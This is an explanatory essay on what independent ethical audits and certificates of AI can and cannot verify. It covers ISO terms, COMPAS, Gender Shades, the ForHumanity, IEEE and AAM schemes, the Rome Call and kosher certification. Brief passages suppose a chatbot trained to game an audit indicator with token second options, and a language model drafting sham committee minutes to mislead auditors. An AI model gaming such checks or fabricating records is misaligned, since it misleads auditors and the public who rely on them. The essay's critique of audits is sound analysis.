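# Independent ethical audits and certification of AI: what they can verify and what they cannot

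## What an audit checks and what a certificate says

In an audit of artificial intelligence (AI), an assessor compares evidence about an AI system, or about the organisation behind it, with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. An ethical audit uses criteria derived from a moral ideal such as fairness, dignity or respect for autonomy. The word "audit" comes from accounting. Researchers, journalists, companies and governments now also use it for checks on software, such as whether a hiring program favours men or whether a firm that sells chatbots has anyone responsible for the harm they might do. New York City now requires audits of some hiring software, European Union law provides for checks on AI products, and some religious bodies want to know whether AI systems fit their teaching.

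An ethical auditor cannot count fairness the way an accountant counts money, so the auditor has to choose something observable to stand in for it. That choice determines much of what the audit can show.

### Auditors, inspectors and certifiers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and determining how far it meets the audit criteria. A criterion is a requirement stated precisely enough for evidence to show whether the organisation being audited (the auditee) meets it. Meeting the requirement is called conformity. Because conformity concerns only the requirement, a company whose rule is to answer every complaint within thirty days conforms if it does so, even if every answer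 is useless.

*Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the data charity DataKind UK, distinguishes two activities that are both called AI audits. A bias audit tests one hypothesis, say that a program rejects more women than men. Outsiders usually run it with black-box access, which means they see only the system's inputs and outputs. A regulatory inspection checks a whole system against a body of law, and examines the code, the records and the staff who use the system. Inspectors need the operator's cooperation or a legal power to compel it, so regulators and professional auditors do this work. In 2020 the paper found no developed method for regulators to follow, and few examples of anyone attempting such an inspection.

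ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. After an audit, the certificate summarises the result in a statement that a buyer can rely on without reading the evidence. Accreditation is formal recognition by an accreditation body that a certifier is competent and works to international standards, as happens with certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. ISO does not certify anyone itself, so an "ISO certificate" always comes from another organisation. ISO describes accreditation as useful confirmation of that organisation's competence, but not compulsory. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report from the University of Toronto and its partners, goes further, stating that a certifier will typically need accreditation for its services to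 be legitimate.

How far to trust any of these checks depends partly on who does the checking. In a first-party assessment, an organisation checks itself. In a second-party assessment, a customer, or someone acting for customers, checks a supplier. A third-party assessor is independent of the organisation being checked and has no stake as a user of the product. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission, an outside consultant who runs a company's internal audit under the company's control is still doing first-party work. ISO/IEC lists regulators among second parties, because they act for the public that uses the products, while ISO's auditing guidelines put them among third parties. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, counting as third-party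 anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include an employee of the same company who works on another team. Someone who meets the phrase "independent third-party audit" therefore still has to ask whom the auditor is independent of.

Auditors also differ in how much confidence they offer. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) describes the two levels that accountants use when they examine something other than past financial statements. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion on the claim. With limited assurance, the auditor reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim was materially wrong, which is much easier to do after a brief examination. The AI Assurance Levels, a scale proposed for audits of the leading AI companies, serve a similar purpose. Brown's firm sells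 AI audits and has an interest in the profession's reputation, but the distinction is standard.

### From an ideal to a conclusion

An auditor cannot test the claim "the chatbot respects users' autonomy" as it stands, because it specifies no measure and no tolerance. Brown makes the same point about "the system is fair". Someone first has to turn the ideal into a principle, the principle into a criterion, and the criterion into an indicator, which is something measurable that stands in for what cannot be measured directly. The auditor can then collect evidence and reach a conclusion. The table follows two imaginary auditors, both competent, through these steps from the same ideal.

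| Step | Auditor who fears manipulation | Auditor who fears paternalism |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Respect for autonomy | Respect for autonomy |
| Principle | People should decide free of pressure and deception | People should run their own lives without a machine overruling them |
| Criterion | Asked for advice on a personal decision, the chatbot sets out at least two options and uses none of ten listed pressure tactics | The chatbot carries out lawful requests that concern only the user, without lecturing or substituting a different answer |
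| Indicator | Share of scripted conversations in which raters find a listed tactic or a single option | Share of scripted requests that the chatbot refuses, alters or answers with a lecture |
| Evidence | 500 transcripts with raters' marks | 500 transcripts of other requests, with raters' marks |
| Conclusion | Conforms if the share is below 1% | Conforms if the share is below 1% |

Suppose a user writes that she has thought long enough about two job offers and wants the chatbot to pick one. The chatbot fails the first criterion if it picks, and the second if it lays out both offers again. ISO hopes that auditors who work independently will reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. With shared criteria they may well do so, but their agreement would not help in choosing the criteria.

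Real assessors have disagreed in the same way. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites the news organisation ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The journalists found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black people as high-risk far more often than white people. Northpointe, the program's maker, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending regardless of race. Both criteria of fairness were defensible, but researchers later proved that an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both when two groups reoffend at different rates.

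Every step of the chain leaves something out. In turning the ideal into a principle, each auditor in the table left out the other's concern. The list of ten tactics then misses other forms of pressure, especially slow ones. A user who after six months makes no decisions without the chatbot may never have encountered a listed tactic. Scripted conversations are shorter and tidier than real ones, and raters miss things.

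Sampling also limits what an audit can establish. Auditors have finite time and resources, so they generally work from samples, as ISO noted in the 2018 edition of its guidelines. If raters find no failures in 500 conversations, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.6%, which is roughly three divided by 500. For a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to about 6,000 failures daily, and even this figure assumes that real users talk like the scripts. Finally, the limits of the test are lost when "no listed tactic in 500 scripted English conversations with the March version" is written up as "respects users' autonomy".

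Brown lists five qualities that accountants check for before using a set of criteria: it should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A recognised body has already issued criteria that pass this test for company accounts, but Brown observes that AI auditors mostly have to develop their own for each job and then judge whether what they wrote is suitable. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group thought an earlier question was who decides what a certificate is for. Early drafts of AI management standards either deliberately left the core meaning of "responsible" open or fixed it in detail without any mandate from society. The group wanted governments to set the objectives, since they have the authority to do so. But if a parliament only writes "autonomy" into a statute, the two auditors in the table have no more guidance than before.

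### Whether the indicator measures the ideal

Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where traits such as intelligence and anxiety have to be inferred from test answers. An auditor can investigate the construct validity of the manipulation score by checking whether chatbots that do well on it also do well on other measures of the same thing, such as interviews in which users say weeks later whether a decision felt like their own. The auditor can also check whether the score merely tracks something else. If raters mark every polite chatbot as respectful, for example, the score measures politeness. The problem is more serious in audits of COMPAS that use police records to measure reoffending. These records show arrests rather than crimes, so if officers patrol one district more heavily than another, the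 indicator partly measures policing.

Even a valid indicator tends to become less useful once people have a reason to chase it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Before anyone audits them, chatbots that offer several options may do so because their developers cared about users' choices. Once a certificate depends on offering options, a developer can train its chatbot to add a weak second option to every answer, which raises the score without giving users any more freedom. How much this damages an indicator depends on how hard it is to cheat. The indicator holds up if the easiest way to raise the score is to make the improvement it is meant to measure. Auditors can make cheating harder by keeping their test conversations secret and changing them often.

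### Documents, processes, behaviour and effects

The conclusions an audit can support also depend on what the auditor examines. Documents, such as a policy, a list of known risks or a description of the training data, are the cheapest to check. They can show that a company has made certain commitments on paper. To find out whether anybody acts on them, the auditor has to examine organisational processes by interviewing staff, following a few complaints from arrival to reply and checking who signed off what. A certificate can cover an organisation's management system, which is the set of policies, roles, records and reviews by which it runs an activity, but a customer cannot learn from that certificate how the AI itself performs. Brown points out that a firm with excellent governance documents can still deploy a hiring model with biased results.

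For that, an auditor has to test the system's behaviour. The best-known example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades, tested commercial face-analysis programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of people with a wide range of skin types. It compared each program's guess at the person's gender with the label on the photograph. The programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The test supported a precise claim, but only about those versions of the programs and those photographs. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK warn that a system which treats men and women alike may still discriminate in other ways, and that developers keep updating systems which auditors test only once or twice.

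Professional auditors have found behaviour harder to assess than process. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits. According to Brown, most of the Act's requirements were procedural, such as having a process for managing risk and following the platform's own policies. The big accounting firms could handle those, but criteria for how the algorithms behaved were largely missing, so each firm had to develop its own from the text of the law.

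Effects on people are the hardest to measure, because this requires data about people's lives and a comparison with an earlier period or with people the system did not affect. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a program that gives child-protection staff a risk score when they receive a report of possible abuse or neglect. Researchers at Stanford compared decisions from before and after the program began. Decisions to investigate became moderately more accurate, decisions not to investigate became slightly less accurate, and the researchers found no large or consistent differences between racial groups. The county had changed the surrounding policy at the same time, so the program alone may not explain the results. The researchers left the effects on children's safety and wellbeing for further work.

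An audit that finds good documents has not shown that they lead to good processes, or that those processes lead to good behaviour and less harm. Kim and colleagues examine both process and outcomes, but acknowledge that they have not tried to show that one causes the other. They rely on the widely accepted premise that it does, and say that a rigorous test would need long studies in several fields.

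### Comfort, knowledge and audit-washing

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power gave reasons to distrust that premise. Since the early 1980s, auditing had spread in Britain and North America from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability, not to evidence that audits worked. An outsider can seldom judge a surgeon's or a teacher's work directly, so auditors check the organisation's own controls and records, and the organisation gets better at keeping records. The audit reassures people but adds little to what they know about the quality of the surgery or teaching. LSE, the London university where Power teaches, says the research also found that audits meant to check outcomes pulled effort towards outputs that were easy to measure.

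*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics had found in Power's earlier argument. It relied heavily on the United Kingdom, lacked a theory of how the effects persist, and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", picking cases in which auditing had already gone the way the theory predicted. The third weakness matters most here, because such cases can show that empty audits exist but not how common they are.

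On the other hand, people behave differently when they know that someone is checking, even if the check is crude. A year after Gender Shades, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same test again. All three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini thought it had helped that the audit named the companies and compared competitors side by side. This is good evidence that a product can improve after a narrow audit, though the test measures accuracy on a set of photographs, not harm to anyone. The case is also a famous success, so it is open to the same complaint about selection as Power's cases. In a less successful case, Facebook commissioned an assessment of its effect on human rights in Myanmar and then took actions that contradicted the recommendations, according to the Ada Lovelace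 Institute and DataKind UK.

Audit-washing means using a narrow or weak audit to suggest more safety or fairness than it showed. For example, if the chatbot in the table passed the manipulation audit but failed the paternalism audit, its maker could still truthfully advertise that independent experts had audited it for autonomy. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that inadequate audits can hide problems and create a "permission structure" around badly designed AI, so a weak audit may do more damage than none. It adds that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, which makes audit-washing easier. A narrow audit that is honestly labeled is not audit-washing, and is often useful.

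Three questions apply to any AI audit or certificate, whether it is backed by a regulator, a company or a church. How was the ethical ideal turned into something an assessor could check? What did the check establish? Did it reduce harm? Answering the last question requires evidence of what happened to similar people where nobody checked, which an ordinary audit does not produce.

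## Turning ethical principles into yes-or-no criteria: ForHumanity, IEEE and media certificates

Several organisations offer AI ethics certificates that no law requires companies to hold. To issue one, an organisation has to settle on one version of an ideal and write it down so that someone can check it, as the two imaginary auditors did with autonomy. ForHumanity, an American charity founded in 2016, explains its method in its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023). The IEEE, an association of engineers, and a media auditor use other methods.

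### The case for yes or no

ForHumanity models its AI audits on financial audits. Few investors can inspect a company's books themselves, so they rely on independent auditors who apply the same published rules to everyone and are liable if they vouch for something false. ForHumanity wants AI audits to earn trust in the same way, and believes this requires binary criteria, each of which a company either meets or does not. A company then cannot make up for a failure on privacy with a high mark for accessibility, and the public can compare one certified company with another.

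BABL AI is an audit firm whose staff hold ForHumanity's qualification. Its paper *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* reports that, in the firm's experience, auditing against published criteria removes ambiguity from the results, takes less time and money than having auditors do the risk and bias assessments themselves, and reduces the auditors' liability. The reduced liability mainly helps the auditors and gives them a reason to prefer criteria that are easy to defend over criteria that are hard to meet.

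ForHumanity drafts its criteria with help from a pool of contributors that had grown from about 1,500 people in 2023 to more than 3,200 by the time of its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026). The drafters start from laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. They listen to companies, but ForHumanity promises that companies cannot dilute the criteria. Ideally, a government or regulator then approves them. ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI systems* also allows for criteria that the market has adopted by common practice. Nobody with a public mandate has agreed to those criteria, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute criticized early AI management standards for the same reason.

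ForHumanity licenses certification bodies to use its criteria rather than carrying out audits itself. These bodies must employ auditors whom ForHumanity has trained and examined. Trainees need 70% on a set of online quizzes before they can sit a supervised, closed-book exam. A firm may not both help a client prepare for an audit and audit that client within twelve months. These rules address some obvious conflicts of interest, but ForHumanity's own income still grows with the number of certificates sold, because licensees owe it fees when they earn revenue from the criteria.

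The company chooses which system to submit, and the auditor examines only what the contract covers. ForHumanity's *NYC Bias Audit*, a scheme proposed for hiring software, makes the company responsible for submitting every system that needs an audit. A certificate for one program therefore provides no information about any program the company left out.

ForHumanity's binary criteria still leave room for choice, depending on whether they use "shall", "should" or "may". A "shall" is compulsory. A company can decline a "should" if it records the risk it is accepting and why it finds that risk tolerable. A "may" leaves the choice to the company, which must record its decision and the pros and cons. Under a "should" or a "may", the auditor can mark the company compliant whatever it decided, as long as the required record exists.

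### What the auditor looks for

Criterion 17, which is typical of the style, reads in part, "the entity shall have a code of ethics adhering to industry standards". ForHumanity's *Code of Ethics* (2022), a page of guidance for auditors, turns that clause into about a dozen tests. Some are quick to check. The code must be public and appear in the employee handbook, so the auditor looks at the company's website and the handbook. The code must also affirm that the company has a diversity policy, an anti-discrimination policy and a separate code for its use of data.

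Other criteria require careful reading. The only evidence for "Must be internally coherent (must not contradict itself)" is the text of the code. A harder criterion requires the code to be detailed enough for outsiders to judge reasonably whether the company and its staff are following it. Two auditors could easily disagree about that, so ForHumanity gives them real codes to compare. It lists Microsoft's among the mature ones, Deutsche Bank's among those good enough to pass, and Facebook's human rights policy among those that fall short. Passing or failing is weak evidence of a company's ethics, because a code can fall short merely for not mentioning a diversity policy, and staff may never read a code that passes.

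No code of ethics can settle every case in advance. ForHumanity uses the term Ethical Choice for decisions that people have to make by applying moral principles, and many of these look purely technical. An engineer who decides how closely the training data must match the population, or how far a model may drift before somebody steps in, is also deciding who will bear the model's errors. ForHumanity complains that companies have regularly left ethicists out of such decisions. Its criteria specify who has to decide and what they have to write down, rather than what the right answer is.

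ForHumanity's *Ethical Oversight* requires a company to have a standing ethics committee with real power. Its members must be trained in human rights, the ethics of algorithms and recognising moral questions, and must support the company's shared moral framework even where it differs from their own. An auditor could check most of this from training records, the committee's terms of reference and its place in the organisation. A company too small for a committee can give the job to one senior officer, provided the certification report notes the added risk.

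For each decision, the auditor expects to see minutes of the debate, written analysis of the trade-offs, a record of the conclusion and a statement of the residual risk, which is the risk the company has decided to accept. The auditor must also see evidence that somebody acted on the decision. ForHumanity explicitly does not prescribe how the company debates or, beyond the specific criteria, what it does afterwards.

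The ethics committee also chooses some of the numbers. ForHumanity's 2026 guidance defines adverse impact as a selection rate below a fairness threshold that the committee sets, and offers 70%, 80% and 90% as examples. Suppose that two companies' programs each select women 75% as often as men. If one company's committee set the threshold at 70% and the other's set it at 80%, auditors would correctly find adverse impact at the second company but not at the first.

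### Engineers and publishers

IEEE, an international association of engineers, runs a scheme called CertifAIEd with criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE (2022) analyses accountability by listing drivers, which help it emerge in a system or organisation, and inhibitors, which hinder it. A plausible driver would be a named person who answers for each automated decision, and a plausible inhibitor would be a chain of contracts in which every supplier can blame the next. The specifications for transparency and bias follow the same method. Listing inhibitors is useful because a company can have every recommended policy and still sign a contract that makes them all ineffective.

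The ideals behind the criteria are very broad. IEEE's definition of privacy, for example, covers the private life and public identity of individuals, groups and communities, and includes "upholding dignity", for which an assessor still needs indicators.

A company applies by giving an assessor detailed information about its product. According to *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*, which discusses the City of Vienna's use of the scheme, a successful applicant receives a certificate stating that the product meets the ethical criteria. This is a stronger claim than a certificate for good policies would make, because it is about the product itself. IEEE also certifies people, as ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications* reports, so a customer who sees the CertifAIEd name should ask whether the certificate covers the software or someone who works on it. IEEE publishes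 a directory of authorised assessors, but it doesn't show how much assessment work they have done.

The media industry's certificate is narrower and more concrete. It comes from the Alliance for Audited Media, a non-profit that audits publishers and advertising companies. The *AAM Ethical AI Compliance Guide* explains what the auditor checks for each control, under eight headings: policies, disclosure, rights and permissions, human oversight, bias, privacy, training and risk management. One control reads "Organizations designate an individual as an AI Disclosure Lead". To check it, the auditor confirms who the person is, reads the job description and finds the post on the organisation chart. Two auditors would hardly ever disagree about the result, but these checks would not show whether the person has ever stopped a misleading article.

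AAM staff do check samples of published AI-generated content for the right labels, but whether something needs a label depends heavily on how the rules define synthetic content. A realistic picture made from a prompt needs a label however much a person edits it afterwards. Text counts as synthetic only if AI generated all of it and people did little to refine it. An article that AI drafted and an editor then reworked would therefore fall outside the rule on synthetic text, although many readers would want to know that AI drafted it. The control on bias applies only to organisations that build, train or modify AI models, so a newspaper that uses a chatbot without modifying it does not have to meet that control.

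ForHumanity and the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM) differ most on whether an auditor may help the company it audits. If a publisher falls short, AAM lists the gaps, advises on how to close them, allows time for the work and then issues the certificate. ForHumanity would require one firm to advise and another to audit. AAM's approach may well improve more newsrooms than simply refusing the certificate would, but it leaves AAM judging whether its own advice has worked. AAM also names only the companies that pass, so outsiders cannot see how many failed or gave up, and without that number they cannot tell how demanding the check is.

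Few certifications have been announced so far. The first went to Integral Ad Science, an advertising-measurement company that already had two other AI certificates (Alliance for Audited Media, *Integral Ad Science Receives Industry’s First Ethical AI Certification*). In April 2026 the Alliance for Audited Media (2026) made the programme part of membership for all publishers, citing feedback from its board and members. The first certified publisher, Editor & Publisher, followed nearly five months later (Alliance for Audited Media, *Editor & Publisher Becomes First Publisher to Achieve AAM Ethical AI Certification*, 2026).

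Mike Blinder, publisher of the news-industry trade magazine Editor & Publisher, described the certificate as "verification that we have policies and procedures in place". The magazine's editor-in-chief said the process had also examined how practices there really worked. Blinder's description is fair, and much more modest than the name "Ethical AI Certification". No control in AAM's checklist measures whether fewer readers were misled afterwards.

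In October 2026 the certificate gained a British partner. ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media* promises consumers, advertisers and regulators greater confidence in how media companies use AI. Whether that confidence is justified depends on the same checklist.

### Can ethics be fully audited?

All these schemes leave a lot out. A common argument holds that they have to, and that better drafting would not help:

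1. Ethical principles are contested.
2. They conflict with one another.
3. Applying them to a particular case takes judgement.
4. A criterion that two auditors will apply alike must remove judgement.

If all four are true, no list of auditable criteria can contain everything that ethics requires.

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), by the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, is a well-known defence of the claim that ethical principles are contested. By then, companies and governments had published dozens of statements of AI ethics, which had converged on principles much like those of medicine. Mittelstadt pointed out that doctors also share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and licensing bodies that can end a career. AI developers have much less of all this, and their employers' interests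 may conflict with those of users. They may all endorse "fairness" but disagree about what it means.

This is a good reason to distrust lists of principles, but people can still check whether something meets a contested standard once the standard is stated. A kosher certifier checks food against Jewish law without needing everyone to accept Jewish law. ForHumanity similarly defers to the law and shared morality of each country. According to its manual, the charity upholds gender equality but will leave it out of the criteria for a country that does not hold that principle. A certified system there could then treat a woman worse than a man without breaching the criteria. A certificate should therefore state which ethical principles the audit applied.

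Principles can also conflict. To find out whether hiring software treats disabled applicants worse, a company has to know which applicants are disabled, but privacy principles discourage it from collecting that information. A scheme can settle this in advance, for instance by letting the company collect the information with consent, use it only for testing and then delete it. An auditor can check each of those steps. But whoever drafted the rule has then made the moral decision for everyone, without having seen the cases in which it will turn out badly. ForHumanity often leaves such decisions to the company's own committee, which will see the cases but has a reason to please the company that employs it.

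Some moral rules take very little judgement to apply. Under AAM's guidelines, AI-generated speech that has a real person saying something they never said needs a label, even if the person agreed to it. A trainee could apply that rule. Applying the same guidelines also means deciding whether content could mislead "a reasonable consumer", which requires judgement. Judgement matters most in new and difficult cases, and people want ethical oversight mainly for those.

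The claim that consistent criteria must remove judgement is the weakest of the four. A jury weighs evidence before giving a yes-or-no answer. Traffic law includes speed limits, which a camera can enforce, and careless driving, which a court has to judge. Judges and lawyers can compare a new case of careless driving with earlier ones, and ForHumanity's collection of passing and failing codes could help auditors in the same way. Financial auditors also use judgement, for example when they decide whether a bank's loans are worth what the bank claims. AI auditors have far less to go on because, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) points out, their industry lacked agreed standards.

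One could measure how far auditors agree by giving twenty trained auditors the same ten codes of ethics, keeping them from conferring, and counting how often they agree on which codes are "sufficiently detailed". If they nearly always agreed, this criterion would be a counterexample to the premise. They might still all be wrong, since people who took the same course can learn the same mistake. Accounting has a partial safeguard against this, because if an auditor accepts an inflated value for a bank's loans, the error comes out when the borrowers eventually default, whereas someone whom a program has unfairly turned down for a job usually never finds out.

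Auditors can reach consistent answers on questions that need judgement if they have enough shared training and worked cases, so the argument proves less than it seems to. It does show that no finished checklist will cover everything, and that outsiders learn least from a "compliant" verdict on the hardest questions, because those answers depend most on who was judging.

### Auditing the deliberation

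Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi reply to the whole argument in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (2021). They describe a structured process for assessing whether an organisation's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The auditor's job is to reveal the values and trade-offs already built into a system, so that the organisation has to answer for them. The auditor does not have to decide what is right.

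They later followed an audit of this kind at the drug company AstraZeneca for twelve months, and published the results in 2022. The main difficulties were common ones for large companies. AstraZeneca had to apply the same standards across departments that largely ran themselves, decide what the audit should cover, and get staff to change how they worked. Measuring the actual outcomes was also hard, even with that much attention from researchers, so a certificate based on a checklist is unlikely to measure them any better.

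An invented case shows how much an audit of deliberation can verify. A company sells software that decides which patients should get a phone call from a nurse after they leave hospital. The software was trained on records from years when nurses seldom called patients who spoke little English, because interpreters were scarce. It now picks 30% of these patients for a call and 40% of everyone else, although their medical needs are the same. Correcting it will take six months. Until then, the hospital could call all the patients who need an interpreter, but this would require two more nurses.

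The company's ethics committee, which has five trained members, meets twice. It hears from a doctor and from a patients' group, which asks for the extra nurses. After a long discussion, the committee decides that the nurses would make the product too expensive and votes four to one to launch without them. If a thousand patients with little English leave the hospital in those six months, about a hundred of them will miss a call they would otherwise have had. In this example, no law forbids launching without the nurses.

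The auditor goes through ForHumanity's list and finds minutes of the debate that include the dissenting vote, papers on the trade-offs, a record of the conclusion, a statement of the residual risk and a plan for monitoring it. The committee set its fairness threshold at 70%, and 30% is 75% of 40%, so by the committee's own definition there is no adverse impact. The company meets all these criteria, but the form has no place for an auditor to record that they think the decision is disgraceful.

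The audit was still useful. A competitor that sold the same software without checking how it treated different patients would rightly fail. Because the first company did check, nobody there can later claim ignorance, and one member's objection is on file for the next committee or a court. ForHumanity also expects a company to publish its ethical risk assessment, so a doctor elsewhere might notice the gap and complain. All of this makes a bad decision more awkward to make and easier to reverse. The certifier could truthfully state that a trained committee had considered the unequal treatment and recorded its reasons, but a "certified ethical" label would be false.

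The record's value also depends on whether the debate was real. A committee that has already made up its mind can write minutes to satisfy the auditor, and a language model can now draft pages of plausible disagreement in moments. ForHumanity's manual lists contracts, correspondence, internal records, procedure manuals, public documents and physical tests as standard types of evidence. Auditors may add to these to get more assurance, and an obvious choice would be to interview the committee's members separately, starting with the one who voted no. Even a sincere debate can go wrong, and ForHumanity warns that one person can dominate a committee or that its members can echo one another.

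The minutes would be more useful to an auditor if the committee had to record what it expected to happen. If it had forecast that no more than twenty patients would miss a call, the following year's auditor could compare that forecast with the hospital's records and find that about a hundred had. ForHumanity's rules already do this in part, since they let a certifier withdraw a certificate when a company fails to keep to thresholds it has agreed and documented. But as long as the company's own committee sets the thresholds, it can protect the certificate by choosing ones that are easy to meet.

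## Turning religious teaching into checkable rules: the Rome Call, kosher, halal and Shariah certification

A religious body might avoid the problem of a company's own ethics committee setting easy thresholds, because it does not work for the company and its members already accept it as an authority on right and wrong. Religious leaders have published a good deal about AI since 2020, and religious inspectors have been checking food factories and banks for decades, but so far there has been little connection between the two kinds of work.

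### Signing the Rome Call

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is probably the best-known religious statement on AI ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics think tank, signed it on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian ministry for innovation. The document ends with six principles. *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*, published by the Rome Call, lists them as transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Each has a short explanation, and the one for reliability is "AI systems must be able to work reliably".

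Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call in January 2023, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024). Pope Francis set up the foundation to study the ethics of new technologies, and it now promotes the Call. Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian, Bahá'í and other leaders signed in Hiroshima in July 2024. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counted eleven world religions at the event and argued that the Call now represents most people on the planet, because 85% of them identify with a religion. That inference is generous, since most of those people have probably never heard of the Call. The technology companies Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce have joined Microsoft and IBM as signatories, according to the Rome Call (2025).

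The Rome Call's *Join Us* requires that organisations wanting to sign have not acted in ways incompatible with the principles. They must also make concrete commitments, promote the principles to their partners and report on what they have done. In return, they join a network and appear on the Call's website. The conditions do not mention an auditor, a date for the report or a penalty for breaking a principle. Since each organisation reports on itself, this is at best a first-party assessment.

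An auditor checking a signatory would first have to decide which wording to use. The 2020 text requires AI systems to be explainable "in principle". The shorter version in the Rome Call's *The call*, which signatories promise to "follow and comply with", requires them to be "understandable to all". A credit-scoring program that its engineers could explain after a week's work would meet the 2020 wording but fail the shorter one. The shorter version also replaces "responsibility" with "accountability" and adds that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does, which an auditor could check by asking for that person's name.

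AI and Faith's *AI and Ethics*, by the research director of an interfaith think tank, compares the Call with more than thirty other statements of AI ethics. Its criticisms are that the Call leaves its main terms undefined and attaches no consequences to a breach. Fortune (2020) predicted such criticism when the Call first appeared. Both criticisms are fair if the Call is supposed to control what companies do. But its stated purpose is to be a step towards a shared language, and the vagueness probably helped with that. A definition of fairness precise enough to audit would have given at least some of the bishops, rabbis, imams and software companies a reason not to sign.

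### Leo XIV on the missing institutions

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is a formal letter of papal teaching on protecting the human person in the age of AI. It asks for more than signatures, calling in paragraphs 104 to 108 for accountability, independent oversight and open discussion of the ethical frameworks themselves. The call for open discussion goes further than most certification schemes do. In the invented hospital case, the patients' group could ask for more nurses but had no say in the committee's fairness threshold. Open discussion would let the group challenge the threshold too. The same applies to lending and hiring programs, which the encyclical takes up later. If the rule is unfair and the reviewer may only check that the program followed it, a rejected applicant can gain little from an appeal.

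On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo told AI researchers at the Vatican that the principles are largely known and that the most urgent need is for institutions to put them into practice (Associated Press, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was in the audience, reproduced the main points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). Leo asked for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can examine decisions about AI, challenge them and get a remedy for any harm.

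Leo is right that institutions are missing, but "known" is too strong a word for some of the principles. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute valued impartiality but measured it in incompatible ways. An international body would have to choose one measure before it could inspect systems for impartiality, and the Rome Call's six principles would not help it choose.

Some people in the Vatican doubt that any ethical code for AI would work. In May 2026 Bishop Antonio Staglianò, president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, told reporters that technology giants would "manipulate it, bypass it and exploit it as they please". He wanted to change the human heart instead, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026). Thousands of profit-driven food companies follow a religious code in detail every day, most of them without such a change, though Staglianò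 may be right about codes that nobody enforces.

### Kosher food: from a verse to a factory

The Book of Exodus forbids cooking a young goat in its mother's milk. Over many centuries, rabbis developed that sentence into a general rule against mixing meat with dairy, then into rules about pots and plates, and more recently into rules about production lines. If a factory makes cheese sauce in the morning and wants to make dairy-free soup on the same equipment in the afternoon, staff must first clean the equipment in a prescribed way. An inspector can watch them do it or check the production log.

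AI and Faith gives another example of the same process. The Torah forbids work on the Sabbath but barely defines work. There was no usable list until the Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic law, set out 39 categories of work, and rabbis still have to decide how these apply to new technologies.

A food company that wants a kosher certificate applies to a certifying agency and discloses all its ingredients and suppliers. A rabbi from the agency then visits the factory. If the agency is satisfied, the two sign a contract, and the company may print the agency's symbol on its packets. The Orthodox Union, the largest agency in the United States, gives each plant a list of approved ingredients and a list of approved products, which its inspectors can compare with what is on the shelves. Inspections range from once a week to once a year, depending on the product, according to the Cato Institute.

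This system replaced a very bad one. In the early twentieth century, customers usually did not know who the supervising rabbi was, and often there was no supervision at all, according to the Jewish Review of Books' *Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System*. In 1914 a group of poultry distributors paid for the murder of Bernard Baff, a kosher chicken dealer who had testified against them in a price-fixing case, as The Jerusalem Post recounts. The law professor Timothy Lytton estimates that half the meat sold as kosher in New York City in 1925 was not kosher, according to the Atlanta Jewish Times' *Kosher Certification Sets Standard for Food Industry*.

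Lytton's *Kosher* (2013) credits the improvement to independent agencies, which brought in common standards, professional training and internal checks. More than 300 private certifiers now work in the United States. Food companies pay them, but Lytton argues that competition has made them stricter, because each agency's symbol is a brand that strict customers learn to trust or avoid. The agencies also depend on one another. An agency that certifies a biscuit usually relies on another agency's certificate for the flavouring, so it has a reason to find out whether that agency is careless. The Forward's *In Kosher, We Trust?* lists this dependence among the market features that Lytton thinks make the certificates reliable.

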